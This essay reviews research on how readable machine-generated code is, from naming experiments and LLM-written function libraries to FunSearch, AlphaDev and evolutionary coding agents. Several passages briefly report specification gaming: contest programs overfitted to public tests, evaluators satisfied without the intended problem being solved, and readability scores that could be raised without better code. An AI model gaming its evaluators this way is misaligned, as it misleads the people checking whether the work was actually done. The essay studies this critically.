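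In a controlled experiment reported in *Influence of Identifier Length and Semantics on the Comprehensibility of Source Code*, Hofmeister, Siegmund and Holt found that programmers located errors faster when names were whole words than when they were abbreviations or single letters. According to Lubo Argumedo's review of earlier work, longer and more informative names help most when a task requires deep understanding. Generated names such as `fn_43` probably put readers at a similar or greater disadvantage, since an abbreviation at least hints at a word.

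Shape of Code (2026), a software engineering blog, says there is "almost no experimental evidence" on how to name things. Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues (2026) describe the effect of comments on understanding as a matter of debate. The experiments with human readers also used code for which good names and comments were available. With an invented function, someone first has to find out whether a suitable word exists.

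### Can a formula replace the reader?

Experiments with people are slow, so an automatic measure of readability would be very useful. Simone Scalabrino and colleagues looked for one in *Automatically Assessing Code Understandability*. They asked 46 participants to study eight pieces of code each and collected 324 evaluations of how well people thought they understood the code, how well they actually did and how long they took. They compared these with many measures of the code, its documentation and the developers. None of the measures, including the standard ones for readability and complexity, captured understanding. Lubo Argumedo mentions a later analysis of the same data that combined several measures and found only a small correlation.

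This should make us cautious about using description length to measure readability, even though description length agreed fairly well with people's preferences between refactorings. But Scalabrino's participants read code that people had written for other people. Length might be more informative when the programs being compared differ as much as DreamCoder's sorting program and its expansion.

### One model explains, another rebuilds

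Bashir, Bowling and Lelis (2023), in *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models*, replaced the human reader with an LLM. They study policies, which are programs that choose actions, for example in a game. Papers on such programs, they point out, tend to print a few examples and simply claim that they are interpretable. Their own measure, called LINT, uses GPT-4 in three roles:

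1. The explainer reads a program and describes it in everyday language, without going through it line by line.
2. The verifier checks the explanation for programming terms. If it finds any, the explainer has to try again.
3. The reconstructor reads the explanation, but not the program, and writes five programs that fit it.

The score is the average similarity in behaviour between each original program and the best of its five reconstructions:

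LINT = (1/n) ∑ B(π, R(E(π)))

Here n is the number of programs, π is one of them, E(π) is its explanation, R is the reconstruction and B is the similarity, from 0 to 1.

Bashir and colleagues tested LINT on programs they expected to be hard to read. Ten C programs that had won prizes for being unreadable scored 0, while ten ordinary C programs for the same tasks, such as calculating factorials, scored 1. The researchers also padded 20 policies that a search algorithm had written for a strategy game, MicroRTS, with lines that have no effect. The reconstructions chose the same action as the original 94.5% of the time without padding, 86.6% with 10 extra lines and 73.2% with 23. A different policy picked at random from the 20 matched the original 73.3% of the time, so by this measure the explanations of the most heavily padded programs were no better than a random choice.

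LINT is cheap to run and evidently detects severe obscurity, but no people took part in the test. Bashir and colleagues say that user studies should remain the gold standard. They also warn that the LLM may have knowledge the intended readers lack, and that a system trained to maximise the score could learn to raise it without making programs more readable. A stronger LLM would probably also raise the scores without making any program easier for a person to read.

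One of their examples shows how an imperfect explanation can get a perfect score. The original policy trains workers in a nested loop, which gives this task priority over everything else. The explanation does not mention the priority, and the reconstruction leaves it out. Both programs still behave the same, because at the start of the game the player can't yet build or train anything else. If the player began with more buildings and money, the two programs might well behave differently, and the explanation would mislead anyone who relied on it.

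LINT is also a poor test of whether a function corresponds to a natural idea. Stitch's `fn0` would surely score well, since the description "multiply two numbers and add three" is enough to rebuild it exactly.

### What people choose to store

Researchers can also find out which functions suit people by watching them build a library. In *Prospective Compression in Human Abstraction Learning*, 60 people recruited online reproduced patterns on a 10-by-10 grid by combining simple shapes, for example by adding, subtracting or reflecting them. They could save anything they made as a "helper" and use it in later patterns.

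Fifty-eight of the 60 participants saved at least one helper, and the average was slightly more than one helper per pattern. Their solutions took about four steps, compared with about nine for programs written entirely in primitives.

Half the participants worked through 14 patterns that each extended an earlier one, so saving finished patterns was a good strategy. The other half had 16 patterns in groups of four. The patterns in each group combined the same hidden part with a shape in different ways, such as adding or subtracting the shape. After the first pattern in a group, the hidden part and the finished pattern have each appeared once. A system that scores helpers by size and past use will therefore score the finished pattern higher, because it is larger. Only someone who expects the hidden part to recur has a reason to save it at that point.

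The researchers compared people with six computer models. Three could not finish both sequences: one had no library, one saved every finished pattern, and one saved steps at random. The other three were a compression system modelled on DreamCoder and two versions of GPT-5.2, one of which could see earlier tasks and solutions.

The main measure was how much a set of helpers would shorten the solutions to the whole sequence, including patterns still to come. When each pattern extended an earlier one, the helpers saved by people and by the compression system both scored close to the best ones that the same scoring rule could pick with hindsight. With the groups of four, people's helpers still scored close to the best, but the compression system's did worse. GPT-5.2 saved regular geometric shapes, some of which people also saved, but its helpers shortened the solutions less than people's did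 in both experiments.

According to the paper, people choose helpers for the tasks they expect, whereas existing systems use only tasks they have already solved. The results are consistent with this, but none of the six models predicts future tasks, so the results don't test the explanation directly. The human score is also based on the helpers that participants saved most often, which filters out individual mistakes. A typical person's own library might have scored lower.

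The study's results support compression more than it may seem. People's helpers did about as well as those chosen by compression with the whole sequence in view. DreamCoder usually has all its training tasks from the start, so its situation is closer to that than to the situation of a learner who sees one pattern at a time. However, two libraries can save the same amount of code with different functions, and the researchers did not test whether other people could read the helpers.

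The difference between past and future tasks may also explain some of the odder functions in learned libraries. A person who expected later tasks to use other numbers would probably have made the 3 in Stitch's `fn0` an input.

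## Function libraries written by large language models

LLMs have learned from a great deal of code in which programmers designed functions for reuse, so a natural approach is to have an LLM write the library instead of searching old solutions for repeated code. The LLM writes helper functions with descriptive names, and the system stores them. For each new task, the system adds the helpers that look relevant to the LLM's prompt. The entries can be Python functions, lemmas (small theorems that help to prove larger ones) or written procedures for AI agents. They have ordinary names from the start, so they don't need LILO's separate naming step.

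### ReGAL

Stengel-Eskin, Prasad and Bansal (2024), in *ReGAL*, start with 66 to 200 pairs of an English request and a working program. GPT-3.5 then builds the library:

1. The system groups similar requests, so that the LLM sees several related programs at once, and begins with the shortest requests.
2. The LLM writes helper functions and refactors the programs to use them.
3. The system runs each new program and compares the result with the original's. If they differ, the LLM can try again.
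4. From time to time, the LLM edits helpers that work in some programs and fail in others. A `draw_triangle()` with a small size built in, for example, fails when a program needs a medium triangle.
5. The system deletes helpers that fail too often.

The last step uses a score:

s = |P| − ∑ 1/nₚ

|P| is the number of working programs that use the helper. The sum runs over the failing programs that use it, and nₚ is the number of helpers in failing program p. If a program with four helpers fails, each of them loses a quarter of a point. Once a helper has had enough uses, the system deletes it if s is below zero. Nothing in this score measures how much code the helper saves, which is the main thing that DreamCoder and Stitch measure.

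With the helpers, the open model CodeLlama-13B improved from 45.6% to 57.1% on drawing tasks, from 42.8% to 68.9% on questions about dates, and from 18.8% to 26.9% on a crafting game. The smaller CodeLlama-7B did not improve on the drawings, and two of the five models did slightly worse on maths questions about tables. The versions with and without helpers both received ten example programs, but the one with helpers also received up to 20 functions and listed which might be relevant. Building the library also took extra computation.

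Stengel-Eskin and colleagues call a Python function "natively interpretable by a human", though they also say that ReGAL's functions aren't necessarily the ones a person would choose. `draw_small_9gon()` has the size and number of sides built in, where a programmer would probably have made them inputs. `get_date_one_year_ago()` does a single subtraction. These functions are easy to read, partly because they do so little.

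### TroVE and LEGO-Prover

*TroVE* (2024), by Zhiruo Wang, Graham Neubig and Daniel Fried, describes a system that answers maths and table questions by writing Python. It makes 15 attempts at each question. Five don't use the library, five use a function from it, and five create a new function. The system then returns the most common answer. The paper reports that with TroVE, people checked programs 31% faster and 13% more accurately. This evidence is valuable because few papers on such libraries involve readers. However, people checked whole solutions, and a solution can be easy to check even if its functions aren't useful elsewhere.

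*LEGO-Prover* (2023) applies the idea to mathematics. Its system turns English proofs into formal ones that the program Isabelle can check. Its prover requests lemmas that might help, retrieves others from the library and writes the proof. Its evolver proves the requested lemmas and rewrites old ones to make them more useful. The paper credits this growing library with higher success rates on miniF2F, a set of competition-level problems.

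### How often the systems reused their functions

In *Library Learning Doesn't*, Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2024) examined LEGO-Prover's published logs. The system had learned more than 20,000 lemmas, but only 1,233 of them reached the prover in the attempts that solved a problem, and only one appeared word for word in two solutions. When lemmas were matched by name alone, which allows for small changes, six appeared in two solutions and none in three.

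They also reran TroVE on MATH, a set of competition problems. Over 3,201 questions, TroVE kept 15 functions and correctly reused two, `is_prime` twice and `is_perfect_square` once. When the researchers switched off reuse but still allowed 15 attempts at each question, accuracy rose in three of the four subjects they tested.

LEGO-Prover's developers had said that many lemmas could not be reused directly but were "very helpful as reference examples". Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2025), in *LLM Library Learning Fails*, tested this by measuring how much of a lemma's text reappears, in the same order, in a proof. Berlot-Attwell, Sesterhenn and colleagues (2026), in *Is This LLM Library Learning?*, repeated the test with more models and wrote the measure as

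soft use = |LCS(L, P)| / |L|

L is the lemma, P is the proof, and LCS is the longest sequence of words that both contain in the same order. A score of 1 means all the lemma's words appear in the proof in the same order. Many proofs borrowed heavily from a lemma, but hardly any two proofs borrowed heavily from the same lemma.

Direct reuse was just as rare in the 2026 experiments. Across five LLMs, the prover was given a total of 1,583 lemmas in its successful attempts. It used 346 of them by name in at least one solution, and four in more than one solution.

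For example, one lemma from these runs states that the product of 2^(2^k) + 3^(2^k) over all k below n is 3^(2^n) − 2^(2^n). The lemma is true, but it is useful for few other problems. It is named `sum_of_powers`, although it is about a product.

### Gains that came from extra computing

Berlot-Attwell and colleagues suggest that LEGO-Prover's higher scores come from using more computation, rather than from its library. Each LEGO-Prover attempt uses 6 to 14 times as much computation as an attempt by Draft-Sketch-Prove, a simpler system without a library. The table gives the percentage of miniF2F problems solved. GPT-4o attempted only a fifth of the test set, and o3-mini and Qwen3-14B each attempted a tenth.

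| Model | Without a library | LEGO-Prover, equal attempts | LEGO-Prover, equal computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 23.1 | 29.3 | 23.8 |
| o3-mini | 19.4 | 27.8 | 15.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 20.8 | 30.6 | 15.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 35.9 | 25.8 | 17.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.2 | 29.0 | 15.7 |

Llama 3.1 is the exception, since LEGO-Prover still did better with the same amount of computation. But when the researchers stopped problems from sharing lemmas, LEGO-Prover with Llama 3.1 solved 30.9% of problems, about the same as before, so reuse did not explain the improvement.

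The results for TroVE are more mixed. With CodeLlama, it kept a lead in some subjects, such as precalculus (20.4% against 15.4% for plain prompting with as many attempts). With Llama 3.1, plain prompting did as well or better nearly everywhere. TroVE did reuse functions often on one set of table questions, TabMWP, including 2,326 reuses of `sum_column` over three runs with Llama. But it answered 57.2% of these questions correctly, compared with 64.1% for plain prompting.

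A third system, AgentOptimizer, also reused its functions, and some of them were reasonably substantial, such as one that computes the volume, slant height and lateral surface area of a cone. But the system scored no better than an agent without the library and cost five to nine times as much, including training. Its most reused function in geometry was called `solve_math_problem_fixed`, a name from which a reader can learn almost nothing about what the function does.

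Berlot-Attwell and colleagues note that these results don't rule out useful libraries written by LLMs. In the 2024 paper, they suspect that MATH gives little opportunity for reuse because its questions vary so much and Python's standard libraries already cover what the questions have in common. In 2026, they suggest leaving the refactoring to a symbolic tool, as LILO does.

### Easy to read because there is little to read

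The critics printed three functions drawn at random from TroVE's libraries. One, `number_of_groups(n, k)`, returns `n // k`, which is n divided by k, rounded down. Another, `is_cube(x)`, returns `x ** 3 == x`. This tests whether a number equals its own cube, which is true only for −1, 0 and 1, so `is_cube(8)` returns false even though 8 is the cube of 2.

The symbol counts used earlier for DreamCoder and Stitch make it possible to compare these functions with older ones:

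| Function | Symbols in definition | Saved per use | For a reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| `number_of_groups` | 3 | 0 | Obvious |
| `is_cube` | 5 | 3 | Obvious name, wrong code |
| `fn_43`, replace matching characters | 11 | 7 | No name, hard to decipher |
| `map` | 12 | 9 or 10 | Familiar to programmers |

Calling `number_of_groups` never shortens a program, because the call is as long as the code it replaces. A system that minimises description length would never add it. The function would still score very well on any test in which people see one function at a time and say what it does. A library of a thousand such functions could get a perfect readability score without reducing the amount of code its users have to read in each program.

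Compression alone is no better as a measure, as `fn_43` shows. A fair evaluation needs to measure both how much the library shortens programs for new tasks and how well people understand the functions that shorten them, because a high score on one is weak evidence about the other. I have not seen such an evaluation of any LLM-written library, and TroVE's experiment with people comes closest.

### Three libraries from 2026

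Newer systems do more to make entries general. *Learning Reusable Agent Subroutines from Experience* (Lei, Yan and colleagues, 2026) presents ARISE, whose library consists of procedures in plain English. ARISE collects the runs in which an agent got the right answer, has an LLM label the steps ("verify alibi consistency", for example), and writes a procedure for each of the most common kinds of step. When the agent later uses a procedure, a separate LLM call carries it out.

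The libraries hold at most five procedures per task, and allowing ten never gave the best result. Average accuracy rose from 38.8% to 67.4% with DeepSeek-V3 and from 68.2% to 77.7% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Costs also rose, reaching about eight times the original agent's with DeepSeek. Lei and colleagues compared ARISE with taking the most common of 20 ordinary answers on two tasks, and ARISE scored higher on both (75.0% to 66.0%, and 68.9% to 45.3%).

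The paper doesn't report how often the agent used each procedure. The text of the procedures matters, because accuracy with Gemini fell from 78.4% to 67.7% when a generic instruction replaced it. Nobody tested how well people could read the libraries, but the paper lists every procedure. The names are clear, but the way tasks are divided into procedures is sometimes odd. For questions about where a character thinks an object is, Gemini produced `formulate_character_belief`, `get_character_object_belief` and `infer_character_beliefs`, which all do much the same thing. For planning meetings, its library contains only `generate_meeting_schedule`, which just restates the task.

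*VeriBase* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger library, built for verifying software. It contains 1,609 pieces of code and 3,239 theorems about code, in about 54,000 lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks proofs. The library was built from 4,191 programming tasks and cost about $431.

VeriBase explicitly generalises the functions it stores. One solution contained a function that inserts a number into a list sorted by last digit. The LLM made the sorting key an input, producing `insertByKey`, which works on lists sorted by any key. VeriBase also requires similar entries to occur in at least three tasks, and merges entries that overlap.

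Merging library entries seems to help. On one benchmark, the LLM GLM 5.2 solved 69% of tasks without a library and 85% with 5,940 merged entries. With 17,145 unmerged entries it solved 65%, so a library with too little sharing was worse than none. All versions had 30 minutes per task.

Only some solutions explicitly reuse the library. Of 661 successful solutions across three benchmarks, 117 refer to library code by its full name and 173 to library theorems, including 83 that refer to both code and its theorems. At most 207 solutions (31%) therefore name anything from the library, although this count misses shortened and automatic references. It also doesn't show how many of the library's thousands of entries are ever used. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the library's quality is comparable to that of human-written theorems, but they base this on success rates (81% against 84% for GLM 5.2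 on another benchmark) and did not ask anyone to read the library.

*DreamProver* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) directly answers the critique of LEGO-Prover, and one of the critics, Xujie Si, is also an author of this paper. The system combines LLMs with DreamCoder's alternation of waking and sleeping. In the waking phase, it breaks theorems into smaller ones and tries to prove them. In the sleeping phase, it groups similar results, writes a more general lemma for each group and deletes lemmas that it rarely uses. This keeps each library below 100 lemmas. The table shows the results on theorems that were not used for training.

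| Subject | Lemmas in library | Lemmas used | Total uses | Proofs that use a lemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inequalities | 41 | 35 | 93 | 71 of 104 |
| Number theory | 75 | 29 | 37 | 29 of 37 |
| Combinatorics | 39 | 19 | 23 | 18 of 26 |

This is far more reuse than in LEGO-Prover. The paper counts any use on a test theorem as reuse, which is reasonable for lemmas learned from other theorems. But the 29 number theory lemmas were used only 37 times in the tests, so at least 21 of them were used just once. The inequality lemmas were shared much more widely.

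Extra computation explains less of the improvement here. DreamProver produced about half as many tokens (pieces of text) per test problem as Hilbert, a rival system without a lasting library. With training included, DreamProver's total was roughly equal to Hilbert's for inequalities and number theory, and over 40% higher for combinatorics, where the training tokens were spread over only 43 problems. DreamProver proved more theorems in all three subjects. In number theory, it proved 37 and Hilbert proved 16.

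Many of the lemmas printed in the paper are textbook results, such as Fermat's little theorem and Nesbitt's inequality, so a mathematician can read them immediately. The geometry library is harder to read. Its `power_property_of_orthic_related_line` involves ten points, four lines and a circle, and looks like a step from one particular olympiad problem. DreamProver's proofs are half as long as Hilbert's on average. Zhang and colleagues use proof length as a stand-in for readability, but they did not test whether mathematicians find the shorter proofs easier to follow.

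## Programs found by search that people could learn from

Some systems search for one good program instead of building a library. They generate many versions, score each one and build on the best. If nobody has fully solved the problem, the best program may contain an idea that is new to its readers. The clearest examples of experts reading such a program and learning from it come from FunSearch and AlphaDev, two Google DeepMind systems.

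### One function left open

Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, introduced FunSearch for problems where good answers are hard to find but easy to score. It works like this:

1. People write an evaluator, which scores answers, and a skeleton, which is a complete program except for one function.
2. The system picks two earlier versions of that function, favouring high scores, and puts them in a prompt with the better one last.
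3. An LLM writes a new version.
4. The evaluator runs the whole program with the new version. The system discards versions that crash, take too long or give invalid answers.
5. The remaining versions join the population, and the cycle repeats, typically for about a million versions.

The population has ten "islands" that evolve separately. Every four hours, the system clears the worst five and restarts each with the best program from a surviving island. This keeps a single early success from taking over the whole search.

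Without a skeleton, the LLM had to write code that listed all the candidate answers in order, and the results were much worse.

### Cap sets

In the card game Set, each card has four features with three possible values each, which makes 81 cards. Three cards form a "set" if, for every feature, they are all alike or all different. A player can lay out at most 20 cards without a set among them. The cap set problem is to find this maximum for cards with n features.

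If each card is a list of n digits (0, 1 or 2), three cards form a set exactly when the digits in every position add up to a multiple of three. Mathematicians know the size of the largest collection with no sets only up to n = 6. For n = 8, which has 6,561 cards, the largest known collection had 496 cards until FunSearch found one with 512, though in only four of 140 runs.

The skeleton gives every card a priority, then repeatedly adds the highest-priority card that doesn't complete a set. The LLM wrote only the `priority` function. Even a bad function produces a valid collection, though a small one, so the LLM can't raise its score with an invalid answer.

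The researchers examined the code and the 512 cards, in the order the program had added them. The first 128 cards contained no zeros. The code checked whether positions 1 and 7, 2 and 6, and 3 and 5 matched. The researchers called each match a reflection, and found that the first 128 cards were exactly the zero-free cards with at least two reflections. This agrees with the count of such cards. There are 2⁸ = 256 zero-free cards, each pair matches in half of them, and four of the eight combinations of matches and mismatches have at least two matches, which gives 128 cards.

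The researchers eventually wrote out the whole collection as a direct construction, which resembles the best possible one for n = 6. Their explanation is incomplete because they list 24 permitted groups of four positions and eight groups of three without saying why these work and others don't.

### How a symmetry improved the search

Mathematicians also want to know how fast the largest cap sets grow. If cₙ is the maximum size for n features, the capacity is

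C = sup cₙ^(1/n)

where "sup" means the smallest number that no value exceeds. The collection of 512 gives a lower bound of 512^(1/8), or about 2.18, but mathematicians had already reached 2.2180 with admissible sets, which are recipes for combining small cap sets into large ones. An admissible set of the kind used here is a collection of n-digit lists that all have the same number of non-zero digits, in different positions. For any three lists, some position must contain the digits 0, 1, 2 or 0, 0, 1 or 0, 0, 2, in any order.

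FunSearch found a full-size admissible set of 12-digit lists, each with seven non-zero digits. This raised the bound only to 2.2184, but the researchers then studied FunSearch's `priority` function, which they print in the supplement to *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*.

The function goes through positions 0 to 11 of a list called `el`. It uses the position `i` only as `i % 4`, the remainder after dividing by four, and compares `el[i]` only with `el[i - 4]`, the digit four places back. Python counts negative positions from the end, so four places before position 0 is position 8. Positions 0, 4 and 8 are therefore compared only with one another, as are 1, 5 and 9, and so on.

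Suppose positions 0, 4 and 8 contain 1, 2 and 0. The function reads a 1 preceded by a 0, a 2 preceded by a 1, and a 0 preceded by a 2. Rotating the digits to 0, 1 and 2 gives the same three pairs, and all three positions have the same remainder, so the list's priority doesn't change.

The researchers noticed this more easily after searching for a more readable version. They continued the search with a new score:

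s(A) = |A| − 10⁻⁶ × r(A)

|A| is the size of the admissible set, and r(A) counts the lists that the skeleton rejected even though they had a higher priority than some list in the set. The idea was that a function describes the set better if it depends less on the skeleton to reject lists. There are only 3¹² = 531,441 possible lists, so the penalty is always less than one, and it never pays to give up a list to reduce it. The new function had nine conditions instead of four. It was longer, but some conditions now compared all three digits in a group, which made the grouping more obvious.

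A symmetric priority function doesn't guarantee a symmetric set, because the skeleton might accept one rotation of a list and reject another. The researchers therefore checked the set and found that it was symmetric. They guessed that larger symmetric sets existed and rewrote the skeleton to search only for those. Each group of three digits then had seven options instead of 27. For 15-digit lists, this leaves 7⁵ = 16,807 combinations instead of about 14 million, before filtering by the number of non-zero digits.

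| Admissible set | Lower bound on capacity |
|---|---|
| Best before FunSearch | 2.2180 |
| 12 digits, symmetry not required | 2.2184 |
| 15 digits, symmetric | 2.2195 |
| 21 digits, symmetric, not full size | 2.2200 |
| 24 digits, symmetric, not full size | 2.2202 |

The bound is still far below the best upper bound, 2.756, but most of the improvement came after people read the code. This is unusually direct evidence that reading a machine-made program can be useful.

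The symmetry was probably not specific to one program. Three of five runs found a full-size 12-digit set, and all three sets were symmetric, although fewer than 1% of sets of that size are. Romera-Paredes and colleagues suggest that FunSearch tends to find symmetric sets because they take less information to describe.

### Packing items into bins

In online bin packing, items of different sizes arrive one at a time, and each must be placed immediately, using as few bins as possible overall. A common method, best fit, puts each item in the fullest bin that has room for it. FunSearch started from best fit and evolved a function that scores each bin. The table shows how many more bins each method used than a theoretical minimum.

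| Test problems | Best fit | FunSearch |
|---|---|---|
| Standard benchmark, fewest items | 5.81% | 5.30% |
| Standard benchmark, most items | 4.94% | 2.47% |
| Simulated scheduling, 100,000 items | 3.79% | 0.03% |

The best program for the standard benchmark scores each bin by how much space would be left over. The score is 4 if at most two units would remain, 0.9 if between seven and nine would remain, and 0.99 if more than 21 would remain. Suppose an item of size 40 arrives, and two bins have 48 and 100 units free. Best fit would put the item in the first bin, leaving a gap of eight that may never be filled. The program puts it in the second, though it would use the first if that bin had 41 units free. A reader can learn from this to fill a bin almost completely or leave a useful amount of room, a rule that works without a computer.

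The best program for the scheduling problems is much shorter. It adds three fractions, reverses the sign for bins with more than enough space, and then subtracts the previous bin's score from each bin's score. A bin's priority therefore depends on its neighbour in the list, for no obvious reason. The program gets within 0.03% of the minimum, but it is much less instructive than the list of thresholds.

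### What kept the programs short

Evolved programs tend to accumulate useless code, known as bloat. An evaluator that measures only results gives a program the same score with or without a useless line, so the search does not select for removing it.

FunSearch has less room for bloat because the skeleton limits evolution to one function. The LLM has also learned from human code and tends to write in a similar way. In addition, when several programs have identical scores on every input, FunSearch favours the shorter ones. The paper's formula has a sign error that would favour longer programs. With lengths in characters and the sign corrected, a program's weight is

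exp(−(L − Lₘᵢₙ) / Lₘₐₓ)

where L is its length and the other two are the shortest and longest lengths in the group. If one program has 400 characters and another has 800, the weights are 1 and 0.61, so FunSearch picks the shorter one 62% of the time. Even an extremely short program could never be more than e (about 2.7) times as likely as a long one. This is a mild preference, so the skeleton and the LLM's habits probably did more to keep the programs short.

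Some useless code remains in the published functions. The program for the 21-digit admissible set assigns 0 to `coeff` and never changes it, but later adds a multiple of its square to the score. In the bin-packing program, three consecutive thresholds return 0.98, so two of them are unnecessary. The researchers had already removed unused lines, renamed variables and added comments before publication, so the original output was presumably harder to read. Other discovered programs have needed similar cleaning, including the Lion optimizer, a method for training neural networks.

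### The instruction AlphaDev left out

In *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning*, Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues (2023) searched for sorting programs in assembly language, where each line is a single processor instruction. Their system, AlphaDev, starts with an empty program and adds one instruction at a time, as if making moves in a game. It earns rewards for sorting correctly and for short or fast programs. Its program for sorting three numbers has 17 instructions, one fewer than the human benchmark. Its program for four numbers matches the benchmark of 28, and its program for five has 42 instructions, compared with 46 in the benchmark.

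Of the benchmark's 18 instructions, three load the numbers and three write them back. The 12 in between form three steps, each of which puts a pair of numbers in order with a copy, a comparison and two conditional moves. AlphaDev's "swap move" drops the copy from the last step.

Call the three numbers A, B and C. The first step puts the last two in order, so B ≤ C. The second compares A and C. It stores the smaller of them, m, in one place and the larger, which is now the largest of all three, in another. A further storage slot, r, still contains A. The ordinary last step goes:

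1. Copy m into r.
2. Compare m with B.
3. If m ≥ B, put B into r.
4. If m < B, put B where m was.

At the end, r contains the smallest number, and the place where m was contains the middle one. AlphaDev's program skips the copy and gets the same result:

- If m ≥ B, the third instruction overwrites r, so its earlier contents don't matter.
- If m < B, then m is also smaller than C, because B ≤ C. So m must be A, which r already contains.

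| Input | A, B, C at the last step | m | Result with the copy | Result without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 1 2 | 3, 1, 2 | 2 | 1 2 3 | 1 2 3 |
| 1 3 2 | 1, 2, 3 | 1 | 1 2 3 | 1 2 3 |
| 2 3 1, first step skipped | 2, 3, 1 | 1 | 1 3 2 | 2 3 2 |

The last row shows why the condition B ≤ C matters. If it doesn't hold, the shortcut loses the 1 and duplicates the 2. DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaDev discovers faster sorting algorithms* (Mankowitz and Michi, 2023), describes the move as a shortcut that looks like a mistake.

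### From assembly to a standard library

AlphaDev's program for sorting three numbers only compares and moves them, so testing it on all 13 possible orders, including ties, is enough to prove it correct. The researchers still had to translate the code into C++ to make it usable.

In January 2022, *Introduce branchless sorting functions for sort3, sort4 and sort5* (Gelmi, 2022) proposed the new functions for libc++, a widely used C++ standard library. During the review, O'Dwyer (2022) pointed out that the code made unnecessary copies of the comparison function and asked why an existing test hadn't caught this. Dionne (2022) accepted the proposal in April, after the contributors limited the functions to a few types of comparison known to benefit. The tests checked that the output was in order and contained the same items as the input. The second check is needed because a program that always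 returned three zeros would pass the first.

In LLVM's *libcxx/include/__algorithm/sort.h*, the swap move is now part of a function named `__partially_sorted_swap`. According to a comment, the function puts three items in order, assuming the last two already are. The name and comment contain most of what a reader could learn from the missing instruction.

The assembly version was harder to understand, even for a programmer who maintains a C library. *Understanding DeepMind's Sorting Algorithm* (Justine, 2023) translated the published code, ran it on 3 1 2 and got 2 1 3. The C++ comment shows that the published code left out the first step, which puts the last two numbers in order. Those numbers were already in order in this test, so the missing step can't explain the wrong result, and a mistake in the translation is more likely.

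The practical gains are also less certain than the logic. Mankowitz and colleagues report that the new functions made sorting up to 70% faster for five items and about 1.7% faster for more than 250,000. They also say they proved by brute force that no program for three numbers has fewer than 17 instructions. *Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev* (Neri, 2023) includes one program with 14 instructions and another with 15. Both use techniques that AlphaDev's rules apparently excluded, so the proof may hold only within those rules. Neri also wrote a plain C++ version that recent compilers turn into 18 instructions. In six benchmark runs, AlphaDev's version took 6% to 29% longer.

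### Why these programs were learnable

| | FunSearch's 12-digit set | AlphaDev's sort |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Python | Assembly, later C++ |
| Length | Nine conditions in a loop | 17 instructions |
| Supplied by people | Everything but one function | Rules of the game and tests |
| Familiar to experts | Admissible sets | Standard sorting steps |
| Lesson | Digits can rotate within groups | One copy is unnecessary if B ≤ C |

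A readable language made it easier to learn from these programs, but it wasn't essential. Experts could compare AlphaDev's program with an almost identical standard one, so they had only one missing line to explain. FunSearch's function had no such counterpart, and readers could understand it largely because the skeleton showed them that the function ranked lists and the rest of the program did everything else.

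Experts could also state each lesson without the program and check it separately. For example, they could check the lesson from the admissible set by rotating digits, and the one from the swap move by going through two cases. This is harder for the scheduling program, because its scores depend on the order of the bins. No experiment has varied the programs' language, length or skeleton to see which matters most to readers.

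### AlphaEvolve and its successors

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, can evolve larger pieces of code. Users describe the problem and supply a starting program and an evaluator. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and Wagner applied it to 67 mathematical problems. According to *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026), AlphaEvolve rediscovered most of the best known constructions and improved several.

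In some cases, AlphaEvolve also turned results for particular sizes into a formula for all sizes. These formulas probably offer readers the most, because mathematicians can try to prove and extend them, whereas a record for one size may be little more than a list of numbers.

Writing a good evaluator can be difficult. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. A program can satisfy an evaluator without solving the intended problem. With FunSearch, the researchers excluded bin-packing functions that used the number of bins, because the functions had to work on problems of other sizes.

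AlphaEvolve may also put less pressure on programs to be short. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes selection methods that measure diversity by program length and complexity. A long program can then survive because it differs from the others, whereas FunSearch would favour a shorter one with the same scores.

Several open systems now work in a similar way. One of them, *CodeEvolve* (2025), matches or beats AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) studied 121 runs of four others: OpenEvolve, GEPA, EvoX and ShinkaEvolve. The runs covered six mathematical tasks in Python and ten programming-contest problems in C++.

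In the mathematical runs, the best program was typically a third longer than the starting program and had 70% more numerical constants. The contest programs, which were already long, stayed about the same size. In a typical run, about 30% of the added lines were exact copies of lines deleted earlier in the program's ancestry. Some of the new code may be useful, but anyone reading the history of a run would have to follow many lines being deleted and restored.

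The most common type of edit was changing numerical settings. Pelleriti and colleagues took programs from the middle of runs on mathematical problems and tuned only their numbers, with 24 trials each. In 13 of 15 comparisons, the tuned program matched or beat the best one from the whole run. One run reached a score of 0.521, while tuning one of its earlier programs gave 0.886. In these cases, a higher score later in the run did not show that the search had found a new idea people could learn from.

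Contest programs could also exploit the tests used to score them. When the researchers ran the programs on hidden tests, they found that two of the four systems had overfitted on at least 30% of their problems, meaning that better public scores didn't carry over. On one problem, ShinkaEvolve improved its public score but lost 1,610 rating points on the hidden tests, while OpenEvolve gained 1,606. Someone studying the ShinkaEvolve program might learn more about the public tests than about the problem.

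Pelleriti and colleagues also reran the prompts that had produced 36 record-setting programs, ten times each. The LLM almost never wrote the same program again, but the new programs typically reached 76% of the original score. Many details of a winning program may therefore be accidental. Comparing the winners of several runs can help a reader find the parts that matter, such as the symmetry shared by all three of FunSearch's full-size 12-digit sets.

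## World models written as code by language models

The programs that FunSearch and AlphaDev found solve a problem directly. A code world model is a program that predicts how an environment changes after an action, and a separate search program, the planner, uses those predictions to choose what to do. Its core is a transition function,

T(s, a) = s′

where s is the current state, a is an action and s′ is the next state. A second function usually gives the reward and whether the game is over. The planner trusts both completely, so if the code lets a player walk through walls, the plans will too. Someone who reads the code might catch the mistake before the agent acts on it.

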